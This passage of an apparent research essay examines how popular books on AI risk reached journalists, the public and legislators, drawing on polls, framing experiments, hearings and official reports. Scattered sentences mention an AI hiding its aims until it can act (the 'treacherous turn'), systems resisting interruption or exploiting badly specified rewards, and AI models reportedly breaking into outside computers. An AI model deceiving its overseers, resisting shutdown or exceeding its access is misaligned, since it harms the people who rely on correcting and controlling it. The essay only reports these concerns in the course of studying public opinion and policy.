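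Researchers are more prominent on opinion pages than in news reports. In *Setting the AI Agenda*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024) found 74 opinion pieces about AI in leading Swedish newspapers between 2000 and October 2023. Academics wrote 31 of them, people from companies 15 and politicians 14. Bruinsma and colleagues name Tegmark as an expert the national media sometimes call on. But the pieces put more emphasis on short-term risks from 2022 onwards, so academic writers did not necessarily spread his concern about superintelligence.

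A researcher could test whether writing a book leads journalists to quote a scientist more often by counting the scientist's quotations before and after publication and comparing them with those of similar scientists who did not write a book. Without that comparison, it is equally likely that publishers gave contracts to people whom journalists already liked to quote.

### What a headline leaves out

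A headline about Russell can fit the harm he fears and perhaps his job title, but not his account of wrong objectives or his three principles. In Entman's terms, it states the problem but leaves out the cause and the treatment.

The *New York Times* headlined its article about Hinton "The Godfather of A.I. Leaves Google and Warns of Danger Ahead", without specifying what the danger was or when to expect it. The article reported that his immediate concern was a flood of fake pictures, videos and text, which is a form of misuse. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) nevertheless includes the article in what it calls a "doomsday packet" of readings.

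Editors can also save words by referring to a film. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (Kelley, Yang and colleagues, 2021) cites a 2016 CBS News survey in which only 19% of people had not seen any of several films about AI, such as *The Terminator*. Most people would therefore understand a picture of a Terminator robot, like the ones the *Daily Telegraph* printed with Russell's remarks. As Goode points out, journalists use Skynet, the film's murderous computer system, both to stand for the threat from AI and to mock people who take it seriously.

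The picture of the robot also changes the argument, because it recalls films in which, as Goode describes them, a machine becomes conscious and rebels against its makers. Readers who saw only the picture would have formed the misconception that Tegmark tried to correct in his first chapter.

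## What the public came to expect: surveys and experiments

Millions of people can see a headline without changing their minds, so researchers need answers to the same question from different years to find out whether beliefs changed. Three American survey series cover part of the period in which the twelve books appeared.

### Three repeated questions

The oldest survey series began in the spring of 2015, nine months after *Superintelligence* came out in Britain, when the Monmouth University Polling Institute telephoned 1,005 American adults. It asked how worried they were that machines with AI could eventually "pose a threat to the existence of the human race", and 44% were very or somewhat worried. The institute asked 805 adults the same question in January 2023, two months after ChatGPT's release, and the figure was 55% (Monmouth University Polling Institute, 2023). The margins of error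 were about 3 points for the first poll and 6 for the second, so the true rise was probably between about 5 and 17 points.

Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) reports six rounds of a broader question, whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The panel represents all American adults, and 3,488 members answered in June 2026. The 2021 version of the question began with a short description of AI programs, so only the figures from December 2022 onward are strictly comparable.

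The third series measures how many people think of AI unprompted. The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns to make existential risks ("xrisks") better known, asks Americans to list three events that could cause human extinction within 100 years and counts how many people mention AI, robots or computers. Its *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* gives the results so far, from samples of about 300.

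| Date of poll | More concerned than excited | Worried that AI could threaten human existence | Name AI unprompted as a possible cause of extinction | Main books published since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2015 | – | 44% | – | *Superintelligence* (2014) |
| November 2021 | 37% | – | – | The seven books of 2015 to 2019 |
| December 2022 | 38% | – | 7% | None |
| January 2023 | – | 55% | – | None |
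| April 2023 | – | – | 12% | None |
| August 2023 | 52% | – | – | None |
| April 2024 | – | – | 15% | *The Coming Wave*, *Unmasking AI* |
| August 2024 | 51% | – | – | None |
| June 2025 | 50% | – | – | *Taming Silicon Valley*, *AI Snake Oil* |
| December 2025 | – | – | 24% | None |
| June 2026 | 52% | – | – | None |
| Later in 2026 | – | – | 34% | None |

In consecutive months, 7% of one sample named AI as a possible cause of extinction and 55% of another were worried that it might be one. The figures are compatible because many people who would not think of a danger themselves will say it worries them when a pollster describes it.

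The Existential Risk Observatory does not consider the 34% very meaningful in itself. Some participants clearly do not take the question seriously, and all participants come from Prolific, a website that pays people to answer surveys. These flaws were probably similar in each survey, so the trend is more informative than any one figure. The Observatory tentatively attributes the latest rise to faster progress in AI and to that summer's news of models breaking into outside systems.

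### Why the dates do not settle it

Pew's figure for concern rose 14 points between December 2022 and early August 2023, a period when none of the twelve books came out. It then stayed between 50% and 52% while four of them were published. Stevens Institute of Technology's *TechPulse Report* (2023) also found Americans significantly more wary in July 2023 than in 2021. ChatGPT and the public warnings of spring 2023 fit this timing much better than any of the books.

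The rise in worry about extinction fits the books' timing better, since seven of them came out between Monmouth's two polls, but ChatGPT was also released in that period. Part of the rise may have come before ChatGPT. Hot Air's *Poll* (2019) reports a survey by Scott Rasmussen in which 57% of voters called AI at least somewhat of a threat to the human race. Rasmussen asked a different question and surveyed only voters, so his figure isn't directly comparable with Monmouth's.

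Even a perfect match between what the books said and what the public expected would be weak evidence that the books influenced the public, because publishers commission books on subjects that already worry people. A poor match does not rule out influence either, because a book may persuade a journalist whose articles reach the public years later.

Comparing groups within one poll is more useful, because if public debate about AI had spread the fear of extinction, people who had followed it closely should have been more worried than others. In 2015, Monmouth found hardly any difference: 44% of those who had heard a lot about recent developments were worried, compared with 42% of those who had heard a little and 47% of those who had heard nothing. The pattern was similar in 2023.

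In 2015, 28% of college graduates were worried, compared with 54% of people who had not gone beyond high school. Graduates were presumably more likely to buy Bostrom's dense Oxford University Press book, so most of the people who feared extinction that spring probably did not get the idea from reading it.

In July 2019, Kelley and colleagues asked people in eight countries where they had learned about AI. The most common answers were social media (45%), television reports (42%), films and television shows (40%), magazine or online articles (32%), and family and friends (31%). Books were not among the top five. In an American panel survey, Brewer found that people who followed technology news were more likely to bring up both the hopeful and the frightening account of AI. This fits the idea that books reach the public mostly through other media, though people who already have views about AI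 may choose to follow more technology news.

### Jobs, misuse and unfair treatment

Fear for jobs was widespread before Kai-Fu Lee wrote about it. In 2015, 72% of Americans said in a Monmouth poll that machines able to think for themselves would hurt jobs and the economy. In 2023, after Lee's book and his appearance on *60 Minutes*, the figure was 73%. Lee does not seem to have made this fear more common, though he may have given people a number to go with it.

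Pew Research Center asked in August 2024 and June 2026 whether AI would lead to more or fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years. The share expecting fewer jobs rose from 64% to 71%, and only 5% expected more in 2026. Pew's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) shows a larger rise among adults under 30, from 61% to 73%.

Young adults have also become more concerned about AI in general. Between 2023 and 2026 the share of under-30s who were more concerned than excited rose from 42% to 55%, while among people aged 50 to 64 it fell from 59% to 47%. Pew's total stayed steady, so it doesn't show these opposite shifts. Many people under 30 were looking for a first job while American office employment was shrinking, which may explain their concern better than anything they read.

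The fear extends beyond the United States. Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy and found widespread pessimism about AI's effect on work and limited knowledge of the subject. In the eight-country survey of 2019, 53% expected AI to cause job losses and 22% expected it to create jobs.

None of the three repeated series includes a direct question about misuse, so the evidence on it comes from single polls. In a 2022 poll listed by the research group AI Impacts, 78% of Americans were concerned about malicious uses of AI. In Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), 71% expected AI to make their personal information less secure. Both majorities are as large as the majority that fears for jobs, but neither figure shows whether opinion has changed.

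The closest evidence on unfair treatment comes from a 2023 Monmouth survey, which asked whether it was a good idea to use face recognition to identify people entering places such as stadiums. Among people who had heard nothing about recent developments in AI, 71% said yes, compared with 45% of those who had heard a lot. Patrick Murray, director of Monmouth's polling institute, guessed that people who followed the news knew the software was less reliable for some races, which Buolamwini and Gebru had done much to establish. This pattern, which did not appear for extinction, is what one would expect if their research had reached people through the news. But people who follow technology news differ from others in many ways that could also explain it.

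### Experiments with sentences and headlines

Researchers can get around this problem by randomly assigning what people read. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) did so in a representative survey of 1,936 American adults in March 2020. Some participants read a sentence saying that AI could improve lives and solve many of the world's problems. Others read that it would bring many dangers and "could spell the end of humanity". A third group read both sentences, and a fourth read neither. Everyone then said how much they supported developing AI, publicly funding AI research, and banning AI. The researchers combined the answers into a score from 0 to 4, where 4 meant full support for AI.

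The average score was 2.59 after the hopeful sentence, 2.41 after the frightening one, 2.55 after both and 2.50 after neither. Only the difference between the hopeful and frightening sentences was too large to attribute to chance, and even that was small. If you picked one person at random from each of those two groups, the one who read the hopeful sentence would be more supportive about 55% of the time.

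Some participants also saw pictures of a Terminator and another murderous film robot. The pictures had no clear effect by themselves, but support was lowest, at 2.22, among people who saw them with the frightening sentence. An editor who illustrates a warning from Stuart Russell with a Terminator may therefore strengthen the warning's effect as well as distort its meaning.

Bingaman and colleagues suggest that repeated or longer messages, or messages about risks to the individual, might have had more effect. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta later ran an experiment on 2,142 Americans, reported in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (2025), and found that good news about AI's effect on the environment lowered support for regulating AI. Framing can thus change what people want governments to do, at least on a subject on which few have firm views.

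Joy Buolamwini and the editors of *Nature* had complained that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 American and British participants. Each participant read either five headlines with their opening lines or none. The headlines were about catastrophe, present harms such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in topic but not in tone.

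The catastrophe headlines raised participants' ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not lower the ratings for present harms, which rose by 0.18 points in the first experiment. Participants consistently thought present harms were more likely than catastrophe, whichever headlines they read.

One result did suggest distraction, as people in the second experiment who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi were testing many hypotheses, which makes a false positive more likely, and after they corrected for this, the result just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The larger third experiment found no drop. Headlines about extinction therefore seem to distract readers from present harms very little, if at all.

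A survey of ordinary readers cannot settle Buolamwini's complaint, however, because it was largely about money and lawmakers' time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people humanise AI, makes the same point about funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

### Hearing the authors themselves

The Existential Risk Observatory used real news items in its experiments, including interviews with some of the books' authors. Existential Risk Observatory's *Paper Summary* describes the first test, in which 500 Americans and Dutch people answered questions, read an article or watched a video, then answered again. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Readers of the summary noticed that a CNN video about Stephen Hawking had done especially well, and one pointed out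 that most of it was an interview with James Barrat, who wrote *Our Final Invention*.

In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory tested seven more items on 350 Americans, 50 for each. Two were television interviews about the proposed six-month pause in AI training, one with Russell and one with Gary Marcus. After each interview, 48% of viewers either named AI as a possible cause of extinction for the first time or moved it up their list. Average estimates of the risk rose by nine points in both groups. Marcus's 2019 book with Davis had told readers not to worry about Bostrom's paperclip machine, but his interview seems to have made viewers more worried about AI.

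The two Fox News items moved only about 30% of people, which the Observatory attributes to lower trust in the channel. With 50 people per item, the difference is between about 24 people and 15 and could be chance. The tests also had no comparison group that watched something unrelated. People who answer a question, watch a warning and then see the same question again can easily guess what the researchers hope to find. The tests show that a warning can change an answer within minutes, but the Observatory did not check whether the change lasted.

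Other campaigners doubt that extinction is the best subject for a warning. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and concluded that messages about jobs, relationships or mental health raise concern more than messages about extinction. They also argue that warnings of extinction have not led to sustained public action. Both groups could be right, since a video may raise someone's estimate of a distant risk without making them want to act on it.

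### A book talk at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, Harvard held a public evening event on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The book is too recent to be one of the twelve, but it makes a starker version of Bostrom's case. Soares spoke for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised objections, including that language models might understand human values better than earlier kinds of AI because they learn from human writing. The audience then asked questions for 13 minutes.

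Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, anonymously surveyed the audience before and after a talk. They asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, assuming that companies carried on largely unimpeded. People chose one of seven ranges, and the researchers averaged the midpoints. Of the about 180 people who attended, 129 answered before the talk and 113 afterwards, and the researchers could match both sets of answers for 89.

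The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but this overstates the change because the middle person had moved up by only one range. Most people (54) gave the same answer twice, while 29 raised their estimate and 6 lowered it. The table leaves out one person who had heard nothing about the subject before.

| Familiarity with the argument beforehand | People | Went up | Went down | Average change |
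|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 9 | 0 | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 12 | 3 | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 7 | 1 | +3 points |
| Self-described expert | 10 | 0 | 2 | −4 points |

These groups had given similar estimates before the talk, so they diverged during the evening. People's confidence in their answers also rose slightly, from 2.7 to 3.0 on a five-point scale, with the largest gain among newcomers. The share who strongly agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority rose from 73% to 85%.

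Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts may have been better able to engage with the objections, but they acknowledge that two people changing their minds is weak evidence. The shift in newcomers' views is more convincing, though it has an ordinary explanation. Someone who knows little about a subject will learn more from an hour on it than someone who has studied it for years. Newcomers' views might have shifted just as far in the other direction after an evening reading Melanie Mitchell.

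The audience was also unusual, since people had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title and their average estimate beforehand was already 50.5%. AI researchers who answered a similar question in a 2023 survey gave an average of 16.2% and a median of 5%. Kestin and Soares had no control group of similar people who did not attend. Forty people answered only the first survey, and if the unpersuaded were more likely to leave early or ignore the second one, the true rise was smaller.

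Soares gave the talk and co-wrote both the book and the study, so he had an obvious interest in the result. Kestin and Soares did not survey the audience again weeks later, when the effect might have faded, as most of the effect of Michael Pollan's book did among the Pennsylvania students who received it. They also did not ask who had read Soares's book, so they measured the effect of attending his event. The paper is open about his role and most of these limits.

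### What experts expect and what the public expects

The public sees more danger in AI than most experts do. For *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2025), Brauner, Glawe and colleagues asked 1,110 members of the public and 119 academic AI experts to rate short scenarios, such as AI creating many jobs or coming to regard humans as a threat. The experts thought the scenarios more likely overall, but saw less risk and more benefit in them. This may be because they know more, but people who expect good things from AI are also more likely to make a career of it.

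*Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study of 1,100 Germans, found that people's overall opinion of a scenario depended mostly on the benefits they saw in it and somewhat less on the risks. How likely they considered the scenario made no significant difference. Much of the argument between Bostrom's supporters and critics was about likelihood, so winning that argument might not have changed how the public felt about AI.

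Experts also disagree with one another. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)* (2025) asked AI experts to name the top misconception about catastrophic risk. One said that people dismiss the risk as impossible. Another thought the pressing danger was unethical corporations, not "evil AI destroying humanity".

In October 2026, Anthropic published surveys of its own staff and of American adults in *The AI expectations gap*. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do, but 91% of the staff who responded expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. Anthropic's employees have a financial interest in believing this, but they also see models before anyone else.

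The public is more worried about AI than most experts but expects less of it. Bostrom argues that the danger comes from how capable the machines become, so anyone who followed his reasoning would worry more if they expected more of AI. Most Americans seem to be worried for other reasons.

### The fear closest to the books

People will agree with almost any serious warning about AI when asked in general terms. In July 2023, according to Kestin and Soares, 70% of American voters agreed that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. HotHardware's *Most Americans Fear AI Is A Threat To Humanity* reports a Reuters poll in which 61% saw risks to humanity. People's own descriptions of the danger are more revealing. In a German government survey of June 2023, people who saw AI as a risk explained why in their own words. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and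 Leonelli, 2025) groups the answers into five themes: lost jobs, loss of control, misuse and weak regulation, data and misinformation, and uncertainty about society. These cover most of the books' warnings, but unfair treatment, the main concern of O'Neil and Buolamwini, is not a separate theme.

Lee's framing of the risk as job loss is the closest to what most people expect. In polls from 2015 to 2026, around seven in ten Americans expected job losses, though the questions differed, and they can picture it happening to them. There is much less evidence that they agree with the rest of his argument, such as his plan to pay displaced workers to care for others.

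Many people also want regulation. In January 2023, 55% of Americans told Monmouth that they favoured a federal agency to regulate AI as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of almost 6,200 people by the Institute for Family Studies, a think tank, also found that most supported firm rules. But in February 2026, 67% told Pew that they had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024. Marcus also wants an agency and distrusts Washington, but the public favoured such an agency 20 months before he published *Taming Silicon Valley*.

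The best stories in these books are about loss of control. An academic interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* named the books by Tegmark and Bostrom and said that their "wonderful stories" made the subject easy to talk about, but did not necessarily make it the greatest risk. Lee's book, which warns of job losses, has no story as memorable as the paperclip machine or the Omega Team, but people could imagine losing a job without one.

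## What reached governments and legislators

A book with few readers can still affect a law if one of them drafts it. Between 2014 and 2026, several politicians displayed, cited or recommended books about AI, and others heard from the authors in person. The table ranks four kinds of contact, from the weakest evidence of influence to the strongest.

| Contact | Example | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
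| A leader owns or recommends a book | Xi Jinping and *The Master Algorithm*, 2018 | Whether he read it |
| An official report cites a book | The White House and *The Master Algorithm*, 2016 | Whether its warnings mattered to the officials |
| An author testifies or advises | Marcus and Russell in the US Senate, 2023 | Whether their books earned them the invitation |
| A government does what an author proposed | An international panel of AI experts, 2023 | Whether it would have happened anyway |

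Chinese viewers look closely at the shelves behind Xi Jinping during his televised New Year address. In the address welcoming 2018, they spotted Pedro Domingos's book and *Augmented* by Brett King, a writer on banking technology. The government had published its national AI plan the previous July, so the display is better evidence of Chinese leaders' existing interest in AI than of Domingos's influence. There is no sign that Domingos's warning about surveillance states made an impression on them.

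### The White House, 2016

Nick Bostrom was in demand as a speaker after *Superintelligence* came out. Khatchadourian reported in 2015 that he travelled abroad nearly every month, including to Google's headquarters and a presidential commission in Washington. In June 2016 the White House science office asked the public for advice on AI and received 161 responses. Bostrom's institute sent one of them, which is among those reproduced in *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded.

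Bostrom proposed four research topics: how to supervise a system when feedback is rare, how to keep it from resisting interruption, how to stop it from exploiting a badly specified reward, and how to infer what people want. Officials could fund work on all four without believing in an intelligence explosion.

Other respondents argued against Bostrom's book. AAAI, the researchers' association whose fellows Oren Etzioni surveyed that year, wrote that most AI researchers doubted superintelligence as Bostrom presented it, and complained that prominent people from other disciplines had reinforced the idea in the media. The US Chamber of Commerce attributed fears of rogue AI to a belief that machines could become sentient, but Bostrom's argument does not depend on sentience. The Niskanen Center, a think tank, wrote that doomsday scenarios belonged in "science fiction novels and high-school debate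 clubs".

The National Science and Technology Council published its report *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* on 12 October 2016. The report cites *The Master Algorithm* only for Domingos's division of AI researchers into five tribes. It also cites Russell's textbook for a list of definitions, and Bostrom's survey with Vincent Müller for experts' forecasts. It does not cite *Superintelligence*. The council traced fears of uncontrollable machines to science fiction and "some influential industry leaders".

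The council concluded that these fears "should not be the main driver of public policy for AI". It reasoned that the government's near-term policy should be almost exactly the same whether or not the fears were justified: address current security, privacy and safety problems, and fund some long-term research. This was a sensible way to avoid a dispute nobody could settle in 2016. But the reasoning does not extend to more drastic measures, such as a ban, which make sense only if the danger is real.

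The council gave Bostrom's topics more attention than his book. It discussed *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by researchers at Google and elsewhere that covers two of his four topics. But the council's wording most closely matches the submission from AAAI, a doubter, which had asked for a new discipline of "AI Safety Engineering". The council's nineteenth recommendation was to work towards a mature field of that name.

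Domingos may have had influence that the citation does not show. The council had asked researchers how a government could tell that human-level AI was approaching. One sign they named was that separate methods would merge into one, which is close to Domingos's idea of a master algorithm. Another was a housecleaning robot as capable as a person. A government watching for that robot would have had little warning of AI's mathematical results in 2026.

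The White House OSTP report's covering letter called human-level general intelligence "very unlikely" within 20 years. In *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*, Hibbard (2016) complained that the report compared AI's promise to that of mobile computing. He suspected that its writers knew better and did not want to alarm the public.

President Obama took a similar view in an interview with *Wired* that month. According to MIRI, he answered questions about Bostrom's book in the interview. He said he had told his national security team to worry more about nearer dangers. He knew of the concern about superintelligence from talking to "folks like Elon Musk", and thought it prudent to watch for signs that general intelligence was coming. If it took decades, he said, later generations were "going to be able to see it coming and figure it out".

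Bostrom's treacherous turn is a reason to doubt this, since a machine that hid its aims would give no clear warning. Obama had heard that some people feared superintelligence, but his answer did not address why they thought it would be hard to see coming. He also doubted that voters shared the fear. Robohub's *White House releases reports focusing on opportunities and challenges of AI* quotes him as saying that most people were worried about whether a machine would take their job. He put *Life 3.0* on his list of favourite books two years later, after leaving office.

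### Parliament, 2016 and 2018

On the same day as the White House report, the British House of Commons Science and Technology Committee published *Robotics and artificial intelligence* (2016). In discussing highly intelligent machines, the committee quoted the 2014 article by Stephen Hawking, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek, which warned that dismissing the idea could be "potentially our worst mistake ever". It named Hawking in the text and the other three in a footnote. Two of the twelve books' authors thus reached Parliament through a short article they wrote with the better-known Hawking.

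Bostrom's institute had a larger part in the inquiry. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher there, was one of 12 people who gave evidence in person. The committee quoted him several times, on why nobody could explain a Go program's moves, the privacy of medical records, and Britain's strength in research on AI's effects. Citing a BBC News story, the MPs also mentioned a "kill switch" that Google DeepMind was developing with Oxford academics. This was the interruption research that Bostrom described to the White House.

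The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2016) also lists a joint submission from Bostrom's and Tegmark's institutes and two British groups. They asked for a commission like Mary Warnock's, which examined the ethics of IVF in the 1980s. The MPs recommended a standing commission on AI, but the innovation charity Nesta had proposed something similar, so the institutes cannot take all the credit. In 2017 the government announced a Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, which took on part of the work the MPs had in mind.

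The MPs drew on research papers, banks and consultancies for their chapter on jobs. They cited an estimate by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne that 35% of British jobs were at high risk of automation within 10 to 20 years, and a Bank of England figure of up to 15 million jobs. Osborne appeared before the committee in June, alongside witnesses from Deloitte and Microsoft, according to another transcript also titled *Oral evidence* (House of Commons Science and Technology Committee, 2016). Parliament had therefore taken up the fear of job losses two years before Kai-Fu Lee's book came out.

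In *AI in the UK* (2018), the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence was more dismissive of superintelligence. The committee wrote that it had discussed both superintelligent machines and a world without work, but believed that AI's real risks were "far more mundane, yet still pressing". It worried about prejudice in automated decisions, systems nobody could explain, and the power of companies that hold large amounts of data, all subjects that Cathy O'Neil had written about. It considered AI-specific laws premature and proposed five ethical principles instead. According to UK Parliament's *UK can lead the way on ethical AI, says Lords Committee* (2018), putting ethics first was also meant to help the economy.

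*AI: Making the UK Ready Willing and Able*, a committee member's article on the background to the committee's work, quotes Musk on AI being more dangerous than nuclear weapons and Hawking on the end of the human race. Musk made that comparison in the 2014 tweet in which he recommended *Superintelligence*. Four years later, legislators still remembered the slogan but not Bostrom's reasoning, which may be one reason they found the warning easy to set aside. *Artificial Intelligence?*, from the British think tank The Entrepreneurs Network, criticised the peers for this and referred readers to Bostrom.

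The Lords committee also recommended a global summit to agree on norms for AI. Britain held an AI summit five years later, but it focused mainly on the kind of risk the committee had played down.

### The Senate and Bletchley Park, 2023

Gary Marcus testified to a Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023, alongside Sam Altman of OpenAI. He asked for a federal agency and for safety reviews before companies release systems widely. His book *Taming Silicon Valley*, which grew partly out of this hearing, came out 16 months later, so it cannot have been the reason he was invited.

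One exchange at the hearing shows how a warning can change as people repeat it. Senator Richard Blumenthal, the chairman, read out Altman's statement that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. The statement came from the 2015 blog post in which Altman praised *Superintelligence*. Blumenthal then suggested that Altman might have meant the effect on jobs, which was Blumenthal's own biggest long-term fear. Altman answered the question about jobs. Marcus later told the senators that he did not think employment was Altman's worst fear, and that Altman had not said what was.

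Russell testified to the same subcommittee in July. He asked for a regulator, a right for people to know whether they are talking to a machine, and an off switch that developers would have to use if a system copied itself or broke into other computers. Three years later, AI models broke into other computers, and the United States still had no such rule. In September 2023, Blumenthal and Senator Josh Hawley published a plan for an independent body to license advanced systems, but Congress did not pass it. The plan resembles what Marcus and Russell wanted, but Altman had also asked for licensing, so the senators had heard the idea from industry too.

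Several authors took part in Britain's summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, including Tegmark for the Future of Life Institute and Mustafa Suleyman for his company Inflection AI. Suleyman told reporters there that governments might have to consider pausing AI development within about five years. The declaration signed by 28 countries and the European Union mentions deliberate misuse and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The quoted phrase is close to Russell's account of the danger, though many researchers used the same language by then.

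The most likely case of governments adopting an author's proposal also involves the Bletchley summit. In October 2023 Suleyman and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, called in the *Financial Times* for an expert body on AI modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. About a week later, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak proposed a global panel inspired by the same model, and governments at the summit backed a scientific report by international experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. But Canada and France had announced plans for a similar panel in 2018, and British officials had probably worked on Sunak's proposal for longer than a week, so Suleyman may have helped promote an existing idea.

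Yuval Noah Harari's access to world leaders, which followed *Homo Deus*, was less formal. Meyer thinks Harari broke an unwritten rule of popular science by writing outside his own field. If he did, that did not deter the leaders. His case is stronger evidence than Marcus's or Russell's that a book itself can give its writer access to people in government, because he had no research career in AI to explain the invitations. The invitations do not show that anyone took his advice.

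### Rules against discrimination

The Obama administration published a report on unfair software in 2014, two years before O'Neil's book came out. In a 2016 report, its National Science and Technology Council told federal agencies to take extra care with systems that help make important decisions about individuals, and to check the evidence that these systems were fair and effective. The report cited an investigation of the COMPAS court software by the news organisation ProPublica and a study of predictive policing, but not O'Neil's book, which had come out five weeks earlier. In Britain, MPs discussed bias using press reports, including one about a Google photo app that had labelled Black people as gorillas.

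O'Neil's clearest link to regulation came through her auditing firm. Colorado passed a law in 2021 against unfair discrimination by insurers' algorithms, and the state's insurance regulator brought in the firm to help work out how to test for it. New York City passed a law the same year requiring independent bias audits of some hiring software. These audits resemble the remedy in *Weapons of Math Destruction*, but that alone does not show that council members took the idea from the book.

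Joy Buolamwini testified to a House committee about face recognition in May 2019, more than four years before her memoir, *Unmasking AI*, was published. Legislators wanted to hear about the measurements from her research, which they could use without the book's explanation.

### What local officials expected

Hearing records show what a few legislators heard, but not what officials in general believe. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed 524 elected officials in 2022 and a separate sample of 504 in late spring 2023, all from counties, towns and cities with more than 1,000 residents. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys, but none of the twelve books did.

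| View | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Government should regulate AI (all officials) | 56% | 74% |
| Government should regulate AI (Democrats) | 75% | 84% |
| Government should regulate AI (Republicans) | 43% | 68% |
| AI's overall effect up to 2100 will be negative | 35% | 55% |
| AI's overall effect up to 2100 will be positive | 37% | 22% |

The rise in support among Republicans matters most for legislation, because it turned a partisan proposal into one that most officials in both parties supported. The researchers cannot rule out other causes, but ChatGPT and the warnings that followed it most likely explain both this rise and the public's growing concern.

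With the two years combined, 83% of officials expected AI to increase surveillance between 2025 and 2050, 69% expected more misinformation, and 64% expected data to become less secure. 48% expected fewer jobs in their own communities, while 17% expected more. The officials were responding to a list of 17 effects that Hatz and colleagues had drawn up. The list did not include loss of control, so the survey does not measure how many officials shared Bostrom's or Russell's main fear.

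Officials' views on remedies match some of the books and contradict others. Among officials, 80% supported stricter privacy rules, 76% supported retraining for workers, and 52% supported audits of hiring software for bias. In line with Lee's view, 58% rejected a universal basic income. But more officials opposed than supported a ban on police use of face recognition, despite the publicity Buolamwini's research had received. Only 30% felt well enough informed to make decisions about AI, which gives their advisers considerable room to influence them.

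### Films, advisers and lobbyists

Tania Mathias, who chaired the Commons committee when it published its 2016 report, compared existing AI systems with the robots of *Star Wars* to explain how far AI still had to go, in Wired-Gov's *Government thinking on AI and robotics needs reboot* (2016). There is also better evidence that a film affected a president than that any of the twelve books did. Bruce Reed, President Biden's deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press that Biden had watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One*, whose villain is a rogue AI, at Camp David in 2023. Reed said the film gave Biden plenty more to worry about. Biden signed his order on AI that October.

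According to Reed, Biden had already seen fake pictures of himself and his dog and had heard how software could clone a voice from a few seconds of speech. In May 2023, Blumenthal opened the Senate hearing with a recording of his own cloned voice reading remarks that ChatGPT had written. Demonstrations like these take less than a minute and convince politicians that the technology works. They convey the risk of misuse much better than the risk of loss of control, which nobody can safely demonstrate at a hearing.

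Advisers and company heads have also had more regular access to governments than most authors. Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in May 2023. The next month his government chose Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, to lead its new AI taskforce. Hogarth had recently warned about "God-like AI" in the *Financial Times*, and that essay may have helped him gain influence, as books do for other writers. In Washington, *Politico* reported in 2023 that Open Philanthropy, which had helped fund Tegmark's grants in 2015, was paying for AI advisers in congressional offices. These advisers could explain a book's argument to legislators who had not read it.

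Companies also lobbied over details that the books hardly touch. *Time* reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had urged European officials not to automatically treat general-purpose systems like its own as high-risk under the AI Act. Someone who spends months on the definitions in a bill may have more effect on what companies must do than an author who helps put a danger on the agenda.

### Loss of control on the agenda

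After *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out in September 2025, Congressman Brad Sherman of California held up a copy at a House hearing and recommended it. He complained that AI companies were not focused on the issue the book raised, and added that its title told people everything.

*Superintelligence* gave Sherman something to hold up and a reason to raise the subject again, but he had held this worry for a long time. In a 2007 speech, seven years before the book came out, he called engineered intelligence a more explosive issue than even the spread of nuclear weapons. He cited experts who had told a House committee to expect a computer more intelligent than people in roughly 25 years, and he described how such machines could help build still better ones.

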